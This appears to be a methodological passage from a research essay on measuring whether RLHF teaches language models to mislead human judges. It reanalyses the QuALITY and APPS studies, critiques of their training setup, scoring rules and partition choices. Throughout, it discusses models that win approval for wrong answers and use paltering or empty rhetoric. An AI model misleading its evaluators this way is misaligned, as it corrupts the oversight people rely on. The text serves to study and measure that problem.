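The difference matters most for QuALITY, because judges could also read the passage. Suppose a judge misunderstands the passage and gives the wrong option a credence of 0.9 before reading any argument. She then reads an unconvincing argument for that option, and her credence falls to 0.75. The study counts her judgment as a false positive, although the argument moved her towards the truth. Another judge's credence in the wrong option rises from 0.1 to 0.5 after she reads a persuasive argument for it. The study doesn't record a false positive, because a credence of 0.5 doesn't count as approval.

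If every judge started at 50% or below, each false positive would mean a judge had moved away from the truth, since approval requires confidence above 50%. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) gives some support for this assumption. It used the same kind of two-option QuALITY question, and judges gave their credences before they saw any argument. The credences lay between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. But those judges had read only the question at that point and never saw the whole passage, so the figure doesn't show what a judge would conclude after three minutes with the text.

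The confidence levels can't fill the gap either. Wen and colleagues warn against treating them as true probabilities, because the payments were not a proper scoring rule. In the QuALITY task, a correct judgment earned $3 and an incorrect one $1.50, so stating confidence accurately earned nothing extra. The payments in the programming task were as follows:

| Choice | If her judgment is right | If it is wrong |
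|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

Suppose a judge leans one way and thinks she has a probability q of being right. Claiming complete confidence earns her 9q + (1 − q) = 1 + 8q dollars on average, and claiming 75% earns 4q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 2q. Claiming complete confidence therefore pays more whenever q is above 1/6. Even a judge who is guessing (q = 1/2) would expect $5 from claiming certainty, $3 from claiming 75% and $2 from admitting that she is unsure. The judges clearly didn't just maximise their pay, since after RLHF many of them approved wrong programs with 75% confidence. But nobody knows how much the payments made their answers more extreme.

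Michael and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring judges with the logarithm of the probability they assigned to the correct option, minus a small penalty for each extra round of debate. They paid the judges by the hour and used the scores for a leaderboard. An RLHF study could use nearly the same scheme.

In a later experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people twice whether claims about COVID-19 were true and how confident they were, on a scale from 0 to 100. In one condition, between the two measurements, people talked to a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned side, which was right about half the time. Their average accuracy hardly changed, falling from 61.4% to 60.0%, but the change differed considerably depending on whether the adviser was right.

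| Adviser's side | Sessions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Wrong | 230 | 61% | 37% |

(The percentages combine results that Rahman and colleagues report separately for advisers who agreed and disagreed with the judge's first view.) An evaluator who averages over all answers could therefore conclude that a model has no effect on its readers even though it has large effects in both directions. An RLHF study should report movement separately for right and wrong answers.

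Asking the same person twice has a drawback when time is short, because the second judgment also benefits from extra time with the passage. For QuALITY, it would be better to give a separate group the passage and question for three minutes without a model's answer. If judges were assigned to the groups at random, this group's credences would be a fair estimate of what the other judges would have believed without seeing the model's answer.

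### Critiques of the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a different problem when they inspected the code. During RLHF, the QuALITY model was given only the first 482 tokens of each passage. They had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 89% of the examples didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The reward models weren't given the passage at all. The model could therefore rarely learn to be right, and the reward could favour arguments for being plausible but not for being true.

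They also found that the published model from before RLHF chose option B in 88.5% of cases. This affects a signaling measure. If a model chooses B about equally often whichever option is right, then by Bayes's rule, a reader who knows this should barely change their probabilities after seeing the choice. Any useful information would have to come from the argument.

Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward. With the original settings, they too found that the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the model and the reward model the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell during training.

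The critique covers only one of the three settings and includes no new study with human judges. For APPS, it notes that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that programs were limited to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the APPS effect.

Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, an earlier posting of the critique. They argue that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that a reward model without the passage simulates people without time to check a long text. A reader objects in a comment that the paper presented its training as standard practice, not as a deliberate simulation of flawed supervision. The objection seems right. Flawed supervision is worth studying, but the experiment gives little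 idea of how large the effect would be in well-run training. *The Policy Cliff* nevertheless calls the result a "real-world demonstration" of its theory.

Another experiment in the original paper suggests that the reward was the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness, accuracy improved and the false positive rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards.

All of this affects whether RLHF in general would produce such outputs, but not how the human judges, who had the full passage, responded to the outputs they saw. An accurate model could still be very persuasive when it is wrong. Suppose judges accepted 70.2% of the wrong answers from a model that is right 72% of the time. The false positive rate would be as bad as in the original study, but only 20% of all answers would be both wrong and accepted. For the original models, the same calculation gives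 22% before RLHF, when accuracy was about 52%, and 35% after, when it was about 50%. A study should report these percentages beside the false positive rate because they matter to users who can't tell which answers are wrong.

### Which conclusions survive

The choice between Skyrms's rule and an accuracy rule doesn't affect the main comparison, because each question has only two cells. The other conclusions are less secure.

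| Conclusion | Effect of changing the partition | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Judges accepted more wrong options in QuALITY after RLHF | Holds for the question of which option is right | A larger sample, including questions that only one model got wrong |
| Judges accepted more wrong programs in APPS after RLHF | Holds if one failed test makes a program wrong, but could reverse for a user with simple inputs | Separate test results and judgments for simple and difficult inputs |
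| The outputs moved judges away from the truth | Unknown under every partition | Credences from judges who haven't seen an output |
| The arguments became less truthful | Unknown, since nobody scored the claims | Counts of false claims and invented quotations |
| Approval rose without better answers | Holds for whole-answer correctness, but wrong programs may have improved or got worse | The average share of tests passed |

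Researchers reporting only what the QuALITY study measured could write that, on questions both models got wrong, readers who had the passage and three minutes accepted the wrong option 70.2% of the time after RLHF with a general reward, up from 46.7% before it. They should add that the study didn't measure the readers' credences without the model's answer.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some evidence from a quite different partition. It labelled a model's language before and after RLHF for empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. In a test where the model acted in a marketplace, all four became more frequent after RLHF, while the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. This agrees with the direction of the earlier result and includes misleading statements that a test for falsehood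 would miss. But the study measured the text and people's satisfaction with it, so the readers' credences are also unknown here.

### Reporting disagreement between partitions

Suppose an evaluator collects 200 answers from a model before RLHF and 200 to the same questions afterwards. The evaluator judges the answers under two partitions, whole-answer correctness and task success, and flags an answer as misleading if it moves readers away from the true cell.

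| Partitions that flag the answer | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 45 | 40 |
| Only whole-answer correctness | 25 | 50 |
| Only task success | 15 | 10 |
| Neither | 115 | 100 |

After RLHF, whole-answer correctness flags 90 of the 200 answers and task success flags 50, with 40 flagged by both. The partitions agree on those 40 and on the 100 that neither flags, for a total of 140, or 70%.

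Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If the two sets of flags had nothing to do with each other, both partitions would flag an answer with probability 0.45 × 0.25, and neither would flag it with probability 0.55 × 0.75. These add up to 0.525. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining possible agreement the partitions achieve:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.525) / (1 − 0.525) = 0.37

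Kappa can't reach 1 here because whole-answer correctness flags many more answers than task success does. Even if it flagged all 50 of the answers that task success flags, agreement would be 80% and kappa 0.58. Two pairs of partitions can have the same kappa for very different reasons, so the evaluator should report the four counts along with kappa.

When two people apply the same instructions, a low kappa usually means the instructions are unclear or someone was careless. Two partitions can disagree without anyone making a mistake, because they represent different questions. A high kappa between them would mean the second partition added little information.

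The most informative change in the table is that the number of answers flagged only by whole-answer correctness doubled from 25 to 50. These answers misled readers about whether they were correct but not about whether acting on them would work. The evaluator should read a sample of them. If most contain a slightly wrong date, whole-answer correctness overstates the harm, but if most give a false explanation that readers might rely on later, task success understates it.

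### Fixing the choice in advance

By whole-answer correctness, the share of misleading answers in this example rose from 35% to 45%. By task success, it fell from 30% to 25%. An evaluator who chose after seeing the table could report that RLHF had made the model more misleading or less, and either number would be accurate. Someone who saw only the published figure would have no way of knowing that the other one existed. (With 200 answers from each model, the fall could easily be due to chance, and the rise is only just large enough to pass the usual significance test.)

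The number of choices makes this worse. Four partitions, two scoring rules and three ways of treating hedged answers give 24 possible analyses. If RLHF had no effect, and each analysis had an independent 5% chance of producing a significant result, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. Analyses of the same answers overlap, so the actual figure would be lower, but still well above 5%. Even an honest evaluator can benefit from this, because it is natural to keep looking when a result seems wrong and to stop when it seems right.

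Published results show how much can depend on such choices. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. The card explains the gap by the larger number of claims per response, and it reports both figures. (Taken literally, the first figure is possible only if at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct. It may mean that errors fell by 23%, which is why a report should include the underlying rates.)

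Weights can also reverse a ranking. In the same card, GPT-5.1 scores 64.2 on HealthBench and GPT-5 scores 63.1. After OpenAI corrects for length, GPT-5.1 scores 50.9 and GPT-5 scores 57.7. The correction is reasonable, but an evaluator who decided whether to apply it after seeing the scores could put either model first.

The record made in the fifth step should therefore cover everything that could change the result:

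- the exact wording of the question and its cells
- the treatment of refusals, hedged answers and cheating
- the scoring rule and the minimum probability, if there is one
- the method for splitting claims, and their weights
- the sample of questions, and the denominator of each rate
- which of the two partitions gives the main result

The last two are easy to forget. Wen and colleagues mention in a footnote that they focused on a different set of questions earlier in the human study and later reweighted them. They may have had a good reason, and nothing suggests that this changed the conclusion, but a dated plan would have let readers check.

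An evaluator will sometimes discover an important kind of error only by reading the outputs. For example, an evaluator who planned to score QuALITY answers by the chosen option might notice that many correct answers contain invented quotations. The evaluator should report the planned result first and the count of invented quotations separately, and explain that the second analysis came later. To find out whether RLHF made invented quotations more common, the evaluator can settle on the new partition first and then apply it to both models' answers to questions that nobody has examined.
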